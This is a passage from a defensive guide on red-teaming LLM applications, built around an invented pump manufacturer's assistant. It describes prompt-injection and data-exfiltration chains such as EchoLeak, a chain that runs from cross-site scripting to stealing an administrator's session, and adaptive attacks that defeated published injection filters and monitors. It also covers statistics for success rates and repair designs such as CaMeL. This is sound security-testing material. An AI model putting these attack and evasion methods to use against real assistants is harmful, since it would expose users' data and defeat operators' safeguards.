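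The other end of the chain, a prompt in a link, was also a known technique. Varonis had already used it against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and was surprised that it worked on the enterprise product too. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) reported another one-click leak from Copilot Personal.

Varonis recommends that testers check whether any permitted domain fetches addresses that users supply. Because of the race condition, a tester who looked only at the finished reply would have seen harmless text and might have recorded a pass, so the team should log every network request from the moment the reply begins to appear.

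### Running the model's code and displaying its links

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on a page that displayed what the model wrote. NVIDIA counts this among the three most significant findings from its red team's assessments. The other two are the broken permissions and write access in document stores described earlier, and software that runs code the model has written.

Developers often have an understandable reason to run code written by a model. For example, when a user asks for a chart, the model writes a few lines that draw it, and the application executes them. Developers may then extend the feature to calculations, database queries or data analysis. An attacker who can influence the model's code through prompt injection can choose what the application runs. Without proper isolation, that can expose everything the application has access to. NVIDIA warns that the risk remains even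 when the command that runs the code is buried deep in a software library behind several checks, because an attacker can wrap the harmful code in layers that get past those checks.

NVIDIA recommends that the application never execute the model's text directly. The application should instead determine which operation the text specifies and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. For a pressure chart, the pump manufacturer's assistant might output the name of the chart function and the log to use, and ordinary software would draw the chart. The drawback is that the assistant could not produce a kind of chart that nobody had planned for. If a product needs to run new code, NVIDIA advises running it in an isolated environment.

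NVIDIA notes that the researcher Johann Rehberger published on the display problem in mid-2023, and that its red team still finds it. The company suggests four fixes, and EchoLeak helps show how reliable each one is.

- Allow the browser to load images only from a list of safe sites. Microsoft did this, and the attack went through a site on the list, so every service on a permitted domain has to be safe as well.
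- Show the full address of a link before the user follows it, or make users copy and paste it. This does nothing about images, and users may not notice data hidden in a long address.
- Remove links, images and other active content from the model's output. Copilot's filter tried to remove links and missed one way of writing them.
- Turn off active content altogether, which NVIDIA regards as a last resort. It would have stopped both the image and the clickable link, but users would also lose useful links and pictures.

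As a compromise, the pump manufacturer could have its own software insert diagrams from the manual. The model would choose a diagram by number and never write an address, so an attacker would have no address in which to put a customer's data. This treats images the way NVIDIA advises treating code.

### Three chains from other red-team tests

The Microsoft operation described earlier also ended with model-written code. Testers found the names of an application's internal functions, then got the model to write a script that used them. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify the search for names as reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker gathers information. The search harmed no user directly, and a team that judged each finding separately might have given it a low priority. The names became dangerous because the application would run a script written by the model and those functions could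 reach private data.

A fixed set of permitted functions might have broken this chain, but only if the set excluded functions that exposed other people's data. A company that hid the function names but kept running the model's scripts would still be vulnerable, because attackers could guess the names or learn them from a former employee.

In the other Microsoft case, the weak part was the video-processing service's outdated copy of FFmpeg, not the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the services the application used, then uploaded a specially made playlist file and checked the response for details of internal resources. The flaw was of a well-known type called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. The Bing service in SearchLeak had the same type of flaw, and Reddy and Gujral put the Teams service in EchoLeak in this class too.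 Updating FFmpeg removed the known flaw, and isolating the component limited what an attacker could do with any future flaw in it.

Quarkslab, a security company, reports a chain of weaknesses that led from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's. Its testers found the chain in a customer's live system and later demonstrated it on a laboratory copy, which they presented as a fictional medical assistant for patients.

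The application set no limit on how many messages a user could send, so the testers ran a ready-made collection of attack prompts and looked through the replies for odd behaviour. They noticed that the chat page displayed images that the model had included at their request, and they then found that it would also run code in a reply. At this stage, the code ran only in the testers' own browser and harmed nobody.

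They then examined the session cookie, a piece of data that tells the website which user is logged in. Websites can prevent code on the page from reading a cookie, but this cookie lacked that protection. The testers could therefore steal a login, but still only their own.

The attack could reach other people through a feature that the page never advertised. Each conversation had a predictable address, and the server did not check whether the person opening a conversation owned it. If an attacker sent an administrator the address of a prepared conversation, and the administrator opened it while logged in, the code would run in the administrator's browser and send the session cookie to the attacker. The attacker could then use that cookie to take control of the whole platform.

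Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model's output as untrusted and making it harmless before displaying it. It also recommends a strict content security policy and a check on who may open a conversation. Making the output harmless would break the chain that leads to account takeover, but without an ownership check, users could still read each other's medical conversations, so the company would have to fix that too.

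The case also supports both sides of the argument about known attack strings. The testers found the first clue with a standard collection, whose authors had presumably never seen the system. They found the cookie and the conversation addresses, which were specific to that system, by examining it. Unlike the attack in Nastaj's test of a logistics company, this one depended on the model, which had to repeat the testers' code. The other faults were ordinary website faults.

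### How likely a whole chain is to succeed

Suppose an attacker plants text in the pump manufacturer's manual and 200 customers ask about the fault it describes. For each customer's data to leak, the search program has to retrieve the text, the model has to follow it, the application has to leave the resulting image in the reply, and the browser has to load the image. If each step succeeds 70% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

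0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

The company should then expect about 200 × 0.24 = 48 leaks. If it halves the success rate of any one step to 35%, the expected number falls to 24. If it closes any one step completely, that step's factor becomes zero and there are no leaks by this route, so it could choose whichever step is cheapest to close.

The choice does matter for other harms. Suppose the company stops the browser from loading outside images and changes nothing else. The search program would still retrieve the planted text and the model would follow it for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of customers, or 98 people. No data would leave through an image, but if the text contained an instruction to recommend overriding the low-pressure cut-out, those 98 customers could ruin their pumps.

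### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the four rates is correct only if success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. In real systems it often does, and the number of leaks can then be very different from the estimate.

| Assumption | Chance of a leak | Expected leaks among 200 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent steps at 70% | 24% | 48 |
| The model always follows the text, and the other steps stay at 70% | 34% | 69 |
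| Two steps always succeed, and the other two stay at 70% | 49% | 98 |
| All four steps succeed for the same 70% of customers | 70% | 140 |
| At least one step fails for every customer | 0% | 0 |

In the last two rows, each step on its own can still succeed exactly 70% of the time. Four steps with that success rate can therefore produce anywhere from 0 to 140 leaks.

Some steps in an attack succeed or fail consistently rather than by chance. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier that looks for injections is probabilistic, while a rule that forbids the browser to contact a certain server is deterministic. A gap in such a rule can usually be exploited just as reliably. Once EchoLeak's researchers had found a link notation that the filter did not recognise, they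 could expect it to work nearly every time. A team that assigned this step a 70% success rate would underestimate the danger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend treating the model itself with similar caution, by assuming that it can produce any output when given untrusted input and will reveal any private information the input contains. This assumption corresponds to the second row of the table. It overstates the risk from a model that resists most injections, but it keeps the company from relying on a rate measured with weak attacks.

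Two steps in an attack can also succeed for the same reason. If developers trained the injection filter and the model on the same published attacks, new wording that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other. But an email gentle enough to pass the filter may also be too vague to direct the model. If 70 of 100 test emails pass the filter and the model follows 28 of those, the success rate at that step is 40%, even if the model follows 70% of emails in a test without the filter.

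The team can avoid this problem by measuring each step only on the attempts that got through the previous ones, as it did with the marker in the manual. Multiplying those rates gives the correct overall rate whether or not the steps are independent. Running the whole chain many times and counting the leaks gives the same answer more directly, but it doesn't show which step stopped the failed attempts.

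Repeated attempts need the same care because they may not be independent. If a customer asks five questions, each with an independent 24% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. But if that customer's browser blocks all images, asking more questions doesn't raise the chance of a leak. In Microsoft's function-discovery operation, the testers had to learn the function names only once. An attacker who knew them could skip that step in every later attempt, so its success rate would not belong in the calculation for each user.

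An average of 48 leaks is also consistent with very different outcomes. If the 200 customers' results are independent, the actual number will usually be between 36 and 60. If they all depend on one shared setting, the average could still be 48, but with a 24% chance that every customer loses data and a 76% chance that none do.

Finally, closing a step prevents every leak only if the attacker has no substitute for it. In EchoLeak, blocking the Teams service alone would have left the SharePoint service, which worked against victims who had accepted an invitation. If the pump manufacturer closed the last step but left a substitute that worked against 5% of customers, the chance of a leak would be 0.7³ × 0.05, or about 1.7%, which is three or four leaks on average among 200 customers.

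## Measuring success rates and ranking the findings

The 70% rates in the leak calculation were assumptions. To measure the actual rates, the pump manufacturer's team has to run each attack many times. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a guide by a security consultant, points out that a prompt may fail several times and then succeed. The team also has to decide which findings the company should repair first, and the success rate alone is a poor basis for that decision.

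### What to record

An attack success rate describes one system in one state. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest combining several runs into a rough benchmark. If results differ between runs, the team has to find out what changed, so it needs a record of everything that could have changed.

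Suppose the team plants the false advice about the low-pressure cut-out in the test copy of the manual and asks about a vibrating pump. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the fine-tuned weights, date of the test |
| Settings | System prompt, filters, search settings, amount of randomness in the model's output |
| Documents present | Saved copies of the manual, the case folder and the case notes |
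| Permissions | An ordinary customer's account, with the live system's file permissions |
| Attempts | 200 different questions, each asked once in a new conversation |
| Test for success | An engineer judges that the reply recommends overriding the cut-out |
| Result | 4 successes, 196 failures |

The date matters because a vendor may update a model without changing its name. The saved documents matter because one new page about vibration could push the planted passage out of the search results, making the attack seem to have stopped working. Permissions help explain failures. If the model tried to open another customer's log and the storage system refused, the model did not resist the attack.

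The team should set the number of attempts in advance. A tester who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts usually overstates the rate. For an attack that works 2% of the time, the estimate averages about 8%.

The questions also have to suit the product. Srivastava and colleagues say, for example, that testers should examine a bank's chatbot with questions about banking. They propose a separate success rate for questions outside the product's subject and caution against comparing different applications by a single rate.

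### How many attempts are enough

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A customer could type 50 messages into the chat in an afternoon. An attacker who has planted text in the manual doesn't have to type any, because every customer who asks about the fault triggers another attempt.

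The same reasoning limits what a team can conclude if none of 60 attempts succeeds. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Statisticians call 5% the upper limit at 95% confidence. Rates much above that are hard to reconcile with the result, but the team can't rule out a rate of 4% or 5%, and at 5%, ten out of 200 customers would receive the false advice.

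This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. The team needs about 300 attempts without a success to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code that Willison reported give a limit of about 0.4%, or four successes in 1,000 attempts, if all three models in that test had the same rate. That is a strong result, but it applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried.

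Rates above zero are uncertain too. Three successes in 20 attempts and 30 in 200 both give a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38% in the first case and about 10% to 21% in the second.

### When repeated attempts are not independent

CAISI's hijacking study shows how misleading the formula can be when some targets are harder than others. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and practically every task would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. On average, only 80% did, which suggests that some tasks kept failing however often CAISI repeated them.

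Both figures would result if a fifth of the test cases never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time. The average for a single attempt would be 0.8 × 0.71, or 57%, and 80% of the cases would work at least once in 25 attempts. This is only an illustration, because other combinations of success rates also fit the averages.

The pump manufacturer's team would therefore learn much less from 60 attempts with one question than from 60 attempts spread over many questions and wordings. If the same planted sentence fails 60 times, the team has good evidence about that sentence but little about the next one an attacker might write.

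The team should also report how the successes are distributed across questions. Suppose it asks 20 questions ten times each, and the attack works 40% of the time on five of them and never on the rest. The overall success rate is 10%, but a customer who asks one of those five questions has a 40% chance of receiving the bad advice, while customers who ask the other questions appear to be safe.

### Checking the judge

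A program can reliably check whether a code word appears in a reply or whether a file has changed. It is harder to decide whether a paragraph about inlet pressure amounts to advice to override the cut-out. Many teams use a second language model, called a grader, to make this judgment.

A grader can miss a successful attack, as a small example in NVISO's guide shows. Its author built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email. Ordinary users were supposed to have access only to the weather tool. Promptfoo, an automated testing program, generated requests for the forbidden tools, and a grader judged the chatbot's responses. The grader passed 93.33% of the cases, but the author read the responses and found a successful attack it had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%.

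These percentages correspond to 14 and 13 passes out of 15, so one grading error had halved the recorded number of successful attacks, from two to one. The author then reran the test with a method that rewrites failed prompts, and the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or 11 out of 15. He credits the method for this drop, though he notes that such results depend on chance. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the whole drop. If the rewriting had no effect, two runs of this size would still differ by at least this much about 65% of the time.

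The grader counted one attack as successful because the reply claimed to contain the requested file, but a model can make that claim without opening any file. The team should therefore use the log of tool calls to decide whether the assistant opened a file, and use a grader only for questions the log can't answer.

Graders can also raise false alarms, which matter most when real successes are rare. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% accuracy for the detector in its automated system. Suppose a grader is right 89% of the time on good and bad replies alike, and 20 out of 1,000 replies contain dangerous advice. It would flag about 18 of the 20, but also about 108 of the 980 harmless replies. The team would measure a success rate of 12.6% when the true rate was 2%. An engineer would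 have to read the 126 flagged replies, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many bad ones the grader had missed.

### Ranking three findings

The team can rank its findings by who can start the attack, how often it works, whom it reaches, what is lost, and whether the company can undo the damage. Here are three invented findings on the pump manufacturer's assistant, most urgent first.

| Finding | Who can start it | How often it works | Whom it reaches | What is lost | Can the company undo it? |
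|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket puts false cut-out advice in the manual | Any customer | 4 of 200 questions | Every customer who asks about the fault | A pump, and possibly someone's safety | No |
| An uploaded log makes the assistant save a false case note | Anyone whose log a customer uploads | 30 of 200 uploads | One customer and the engineers on the case | Time and the cost of a wrong repair | Mostly, if someone notices the note |
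| A chat message makes the assistant answer in rude verse | Any customer | 160 of 200 messages | The customer who asked for it | Some dignity | There is little to undo |

Sorting by success rate would reverse this order. The rude verse works 80% of the time, but a customer has to ask for it, and it harms nobody, except perhaps by embarrassing the company. The cut-out advice works only 2% of the time. But if 200 customers a year ask about the fault, the system would tell about four of them to disable a safety device, which is worse than writing 160 rude poems. Given the uncertainty in the measurement, the true number of customers given this advice could be anywhere from one to ten.

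The 2% rate applies only once the false advice is in the manual. It doesn't include the chance that a technical writer copies the advice there, which the team may have tested with only one ticket. One trial is enough to show that the route exists, but not to estimate how often it works. Even if writers caught half of such tickets, a determined customer would need to file only two on average.

Judging an attack's success rate also requires knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. A contractor may be able to plant text in only one log, while a customer can keep trying in the chat. If the harm is the same, an attack with a 2% success rate is therefore more serious in the chat than in the log.

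A company could sort findings first by what is lost and whether it can be undone, then use the other three answers to order findings of similar severity. Scoring each answer from one to three and adding the scores would also put the cut-out advice first here, but with a sum, several minor problems can outweigh a severe one. The ranking may need to change when the facts do. For example, if the storage system kept no earlier versions of the case notes, the second finding would be more serious whenever the assistant could overwrite a genuine note.

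Wei and colleagues rank findings by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Novelty is useful in research, which aims to discover unfamiliar kinds of failure. It should not affect the pump manufacturer's ranking, because an old attack can damage a pump as badly as a new one.

### Where standard severity scores fit poorly

Software flaws usually get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a published formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or higher as critical.

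The Context7 flaw shows how much can depend on the scoring. VulnCheck gave it a medium score of 6.4 under version 4.0 of the scoring system. It judged that the attack works over the internet, is not complex, requires only a basic account and at most a routine action by a user, and does all its harm outside Context7.

Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing, rates the same flaw 9, or critical, and attributes the rating to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). CraftedSignal, a feed of security notices, also lists a 9 but labels the severity "high". NVD's record does not support the critical rating, because it contains only VulnCheck's score of 6.4. HOL still listed that score in November, after the source record changed in October.

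The 9 may come from an older version of the scoring system. Translating VulnCheck's answers as closely as possible into version 3.1 gives 9.0. Version 3.1 counts high losses in full even when they occur outside the vulnerable product, whereas version 4.0 scores losses inside and outside the product separately and gives less weight to those outside. Neither Security Arsenal nor CraftedSignal states which version it used, so this is a guess.

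Other flaws do receive different labels under the two versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7062* (2026) rates a flaw in the program context-sync as medium (5.5) under version 4.0 and high (7.3) under version 3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7629* (2026) rates a flaw in an add-on for the coding tool Cursor as low (2.1) under version 4.0 and medium (6.3) under version 3. A company that repairs every high-severity flaw within a week might fix the context-sync flaw or leave it for later, depending on which version's score its software reads. Anyone who quotes a score should also give the version and the assessor's answers.

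Even a correct CVSS score would be a poor guide to the findings in the table. CVSS rates an attack's complexity only as low or high and doesn't record how often the attack works, so attacks that succeed 2% and 80% of the time could receive the same score. The scores in public records are also usually base scores, which leave out the setting in which a company uses the product.

CVSS's standard questions about loss don't suit false repair advice either, because they concern the secrecy, accuracy and availability of computer systems, and the cut-out advice ruins a pump. Version 4.0 lets a company adjust a score for its own circumstances, including danger to people. The pump manufacturer could do that, but it would still need the measured success rate and the list of people the advice could reach. CVSS works better for an ordinary flaw in one component, such as the outdated video program in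 the Microsoft case.

### What automated tools do well

Automation makes these measurements practical when they require hundreds of versions of a question. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft's red team, can send prompts in bulk, convert them into other forms and score the responses. Another open-source program, garak, uses "probes" to send prompts designed to cause a particular kind of failure and "detectors" to check the responses for it. Both can repeat a test overnight after every change to the system.

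Many of garak's probes use fixed prompts, so developers can train models to resist them. Newer tools train a model to write the attacks. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to do this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They gave a larger model a goal in plain language, and it wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme. Qwen3-8B then wrote attacks, and a judge model used the marking scheme to decide whether each had worked. A successful attack earned a high reward, a well-formed attack that failed earned a lower one, and an unusable output earned the lowest.

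After training, the model produced more successful attacks than before, even for goals the researchers had kept out of its training. For those goals, garak's detectors, which the model had never trained against, judged the results. This matters because an attacker trained against one judge may learn only what that judge rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with an ordinary content filter might learn to provoke only swearing, even though the filter can detect many other problems. They tested their method on two models without a company's documents or tools, so the results do not show how well it would work on a deployed system.

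Wei and colleagues compared an automated search with human experts. Their program attacked gpt-oss-20b and had to find failures in each of six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. It altered known prompts and kept the new versions that either worked better or added variety. A search that ignores variety tends to produce hundreds of versions of one successful prompt.

It found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 21 were severe. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates 18, and an earlier automated attacker 23. The difference is large, but a limit on queries may suit a program better than a limit on time or money would. It at least measures something different, since people can think for an hour between two queries without using up their limit. The researchers also chose the six categories in advance. The target was again a model rather than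 a product, and the experts had no manual to examine or technical writers to question.

An agent's actions can be measured as well as its final answer. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, use those actions to train an attacking program. For each of the attacker's goals, they specify a sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. The program plants text in one place that the agent will read, lets the agent run, and compares the agent's actions with that sequence. It then trains on the difference between attacks that got further and attacks that stopped early, so failed attacks also provide training data. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal.

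In the pump manufacturer's system, an attack might have to make the assistant list the case files, open another customer's log and put the log's contents in an image address. An attack that made the assistant open the log but not write the address would have completed two of the three steps. A test that recorded only leaks would score it the same as an attack that had no effect.

Zhu and Yang tested their method on the four environments of AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used. In the Slack environment, which simulates workplace messaging, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. The attacker could plant text only once and could not change the user's request. But the researchers assumed the red team knew the goal and the tool calls needed to reach it, and the framework determined where the text could go.

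They also warn that a weak agent may appear safe only because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack. If the pump manufacturer's current model fails to leak a log because it can't put together a valid tool call, a better model might leak it. The team should therefore measure how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks as well as how often attacks succeed, and note why each unsuccessful attack failed.

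### Where people are still needed

Padmakumar and colleagues see automation as a complement to human testers, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that human oversight is still necessary. In all three experiments, people had already decided what counted as harm. For the pump manufacturer, somebody had to know that a cut-out protects the seal before a program could search for ways to make the assistant recommend overriding it. Somebody also had to ask the technical writers where their troubleshooting text came from, because a program connected only to the chat could fail to learn this however many messages it sent.

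An automated test of NVISO's chatbot produced two successful attacks in 15 cases. A person who read the code would know that every forbidden tool was exposed, because the application never checked whether the user was allowed to call a tool and left that decision entirely to the model. That person could report the fault without running a single attack. The company should rank such a finding as though the attack always works, because the measured rate depends only on how persuasive the test prompts were.

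## Repairing the weakness and testing the repair

When the pump manufacturer's red team reports a successful attack, the developers can block the text it used, make the model or its filter more resistant, or change the system so that text from that source can no longer cause the harm. Any of these can make the reported attack fail, so repeating the original test won't show which other attacks still work.

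### Three repairs for a false case note

The team found that an uploaded log could make the assistant save a false case note, which happened in 30 of 200 uploads. For example, a contractor might write a sentence in the log telling the assistant to record that the motor had failed.

The quickest repair is a rule that rejects any upload containing that sentence. It might take an hour to write, and it is worth having if somebody is already using the attack, but the contractor can quickly get around it by rewording the sentence.

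The developers could instead train the model on many logs with planted instructions, or add a filter model that checks everything the assistant reads for injections. Either may stop injections with wordings that nobody has reported yet, though it is hard to predict how many.

The developers could remove the route by having a separate model read the log. This model would have no tools and would return only a few numbers, such as the lowest inlet pressure and the number of shutdowns. Ordinary software would check that they are numbers and pass them to the assistant that writes the notes. The assistant would never receive the log's text, so the contractor's sentence could not reach it, however it was worded.

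| Variant | Block the sentence | More resistant model or filter | Remove the route from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in another log | Stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it |
| Reworded or translated instruction in a log | Misses it | May stop it | Stops it |
| Same instruction in a manual page | Misses it | May stop it | Misses it |
| False pressure readings and no instruction | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

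The more resistant model or filter is the only repair here that might help with the manual page, because the other two apply only to uploads. None of the three catches false readings, because that would require comparing the readings with data from the pump's own controller. Removing the route also means the assistant will no longer receive useful notes, such as a technician's log entry that a sensor was disconnected until nine o'clock.

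### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The best-known test of more resistant models and filters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They objected that earlier evaluations had used fixed lists of attacks or general attack programs that took no account of the defence, so they used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence.

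All their attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposed a text, scored the system's response, kept the most promising texts and used them to write new ones. In one version, a language model wrote the new texts, using up to 800 queries to the target. If the target had a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score. In another, the researchers trained an attacking model by rewarding success, and gave it the methods section of the defence's paper. They used gradients against only one defence. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

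The researchers tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten defences against prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more for all three |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
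| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the search program reached 96% in the same framework. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

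These high rates depend partly on the model behind the defence. With no defence, fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 30% of the time and the search succeeded every time. With Spotlighting, the rates were 28% and 99%, so Spotlighting did little even against fixed attacks. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks with or without a defence. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone, and between 47% and 81% of the time when the researchers added one of seven defences.

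Most of the defences did not make the attacker work much harder either. Without a defence, the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working text. It needed 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, the highest figure for that model. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

People did better than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. But a typical attempt by a person still failed. In one scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. That could be worthwhile for a company with few attackers, even though somebody still succeeded.

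The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the attackers had more computing power and feedback than most outsiders would have. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how often it would fail in a working product. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Replies and later tests

Later studies also find that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, though the difference varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each defence. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the difference was only 11.5 percentage points. The paper criticises existing defences for judging pieces of text separately instead of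 checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) defends detection, arguing that an attacker will find it harder to evade several methods at once if each works in an unrelated way. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined filters, but most of those filters were similar. All but Google's proprietary Model Armor were small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious prompts. The result therefore doesn't rule out that combining less similar methods would work.

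Adapting an attack may also require less expertise than it used to. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and write attacks tailored to them. The tailored attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's own code was the only one that held. It examined each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is promising for protecting a password, because a program can search a reply for text it already knows, but a false case note is harder for a program to recognise.

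### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

The repair that replaced the log with a few numbers belongs to a family of designs that assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. The paper describes six patterns, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

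The strictest pattern is the action-selector, in which the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. The pump manufacturer's assistant could then send customers a link to their case but could not diagnose a pump. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A planted sentence can still change the contents of a planned call, though it can't add a new one. This pattern alone would not prevent the false note, because saving a note would already be part of the plan.

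The map-reduce pattern gives each untrusted document to a separate model without dangerous tools and restricts what that model may return, for example to yes or no. In the more general dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and uses the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers, and the privileged model can pass them to a tool without reading them. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes its plan as a program.

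The context-minimisation pattern deals with attacks by the users themselves. The application turns the user's request into something limited, such as a database query, and removes the original wording before the model writes its reply.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed version of code-then-execute. Suppose a technician asks the assistant to note the lowest pressure in a log. The privileged model, which sees only this request, writes a short program to open the log, have the quarantined model find the pressure, and save the answer in the case notes. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against a fixed policy before every tool call. If the log contained an instruction to open another customer's case, the quarantined model might obey it but would have no tool for opening the case.

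According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injections it was meant to stop succeeded. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a CaMeL design eliminated leaks and still produced useful summaries of 9 out of 10 web pages, but what the agent had to do next never depended on a page's content.

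The loss of usefulness can be far greater when the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. They built 60 tasks that all require it, and found that CaMeL's reliance on its initial plan made it much less useful. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in this benchmark. Diagnosing a pump could cause the same difficulty, since the readings in the log may determine which manual page the assistant needs.

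CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. It controls actions rather than the content of answers, so a false manual page could still lead the assistant to advise a customer to override the low-pressure cut-out. Its developers demonstrated two side channels, indirect ways for information to escape without passing through the checks. CaMeL treats everything the user enters as trusted, so it mislabels a stranger's text that the user pastes in. When an action has to depend on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting that an email proposes, CaMeL asks the user to approve it, but users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

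A company can also restrict the tools without redesigning the agent. Progent does this by checking each tool call against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* tested it on a small open model and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, though the researchers acknowledge that this attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same idea.

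*INFUSE* obtained much worse results with agents that run commands. It adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to this setting, and neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. On three of the four models with usable measurements, Progent also lowered the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75%. These were simplified versions, so the results may not apply to the full systems. But a company that builds its own version of a published design would also have a simplified system, and should test it before relying on the published figures.

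### Running the retest

Suppose the pump manufacturer's developers pass the assistant only the numbers from each log. The team first repeats the original attack with the same 200 uploads. If it finds no false notes, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.5%. The team should also inspect the assistant's complete input to confirm that it contains none of the log's text. This inspection is better evidence than any number of failed attacks because it shows that the instruction never reached the assistant.

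Someone other than the repair's developer should then write new attacks, since the developer will tend to think of the cases it already handles. The tester should know exactly how the repair works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. The team can't count on downloading a good adaptive attacker instead, because the only open-source one that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce had very little success even against older models.

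The team also has to test related attacks, because fixing one route often leaves another open, as happened with Copilot when SearchLeak followed EchoLeak. The team can put the instruction to save a false note in a manual page, a chat message and a photograph. It can also check whether an instruction in a log can still cause a different harm, such as a false reply to the customer.

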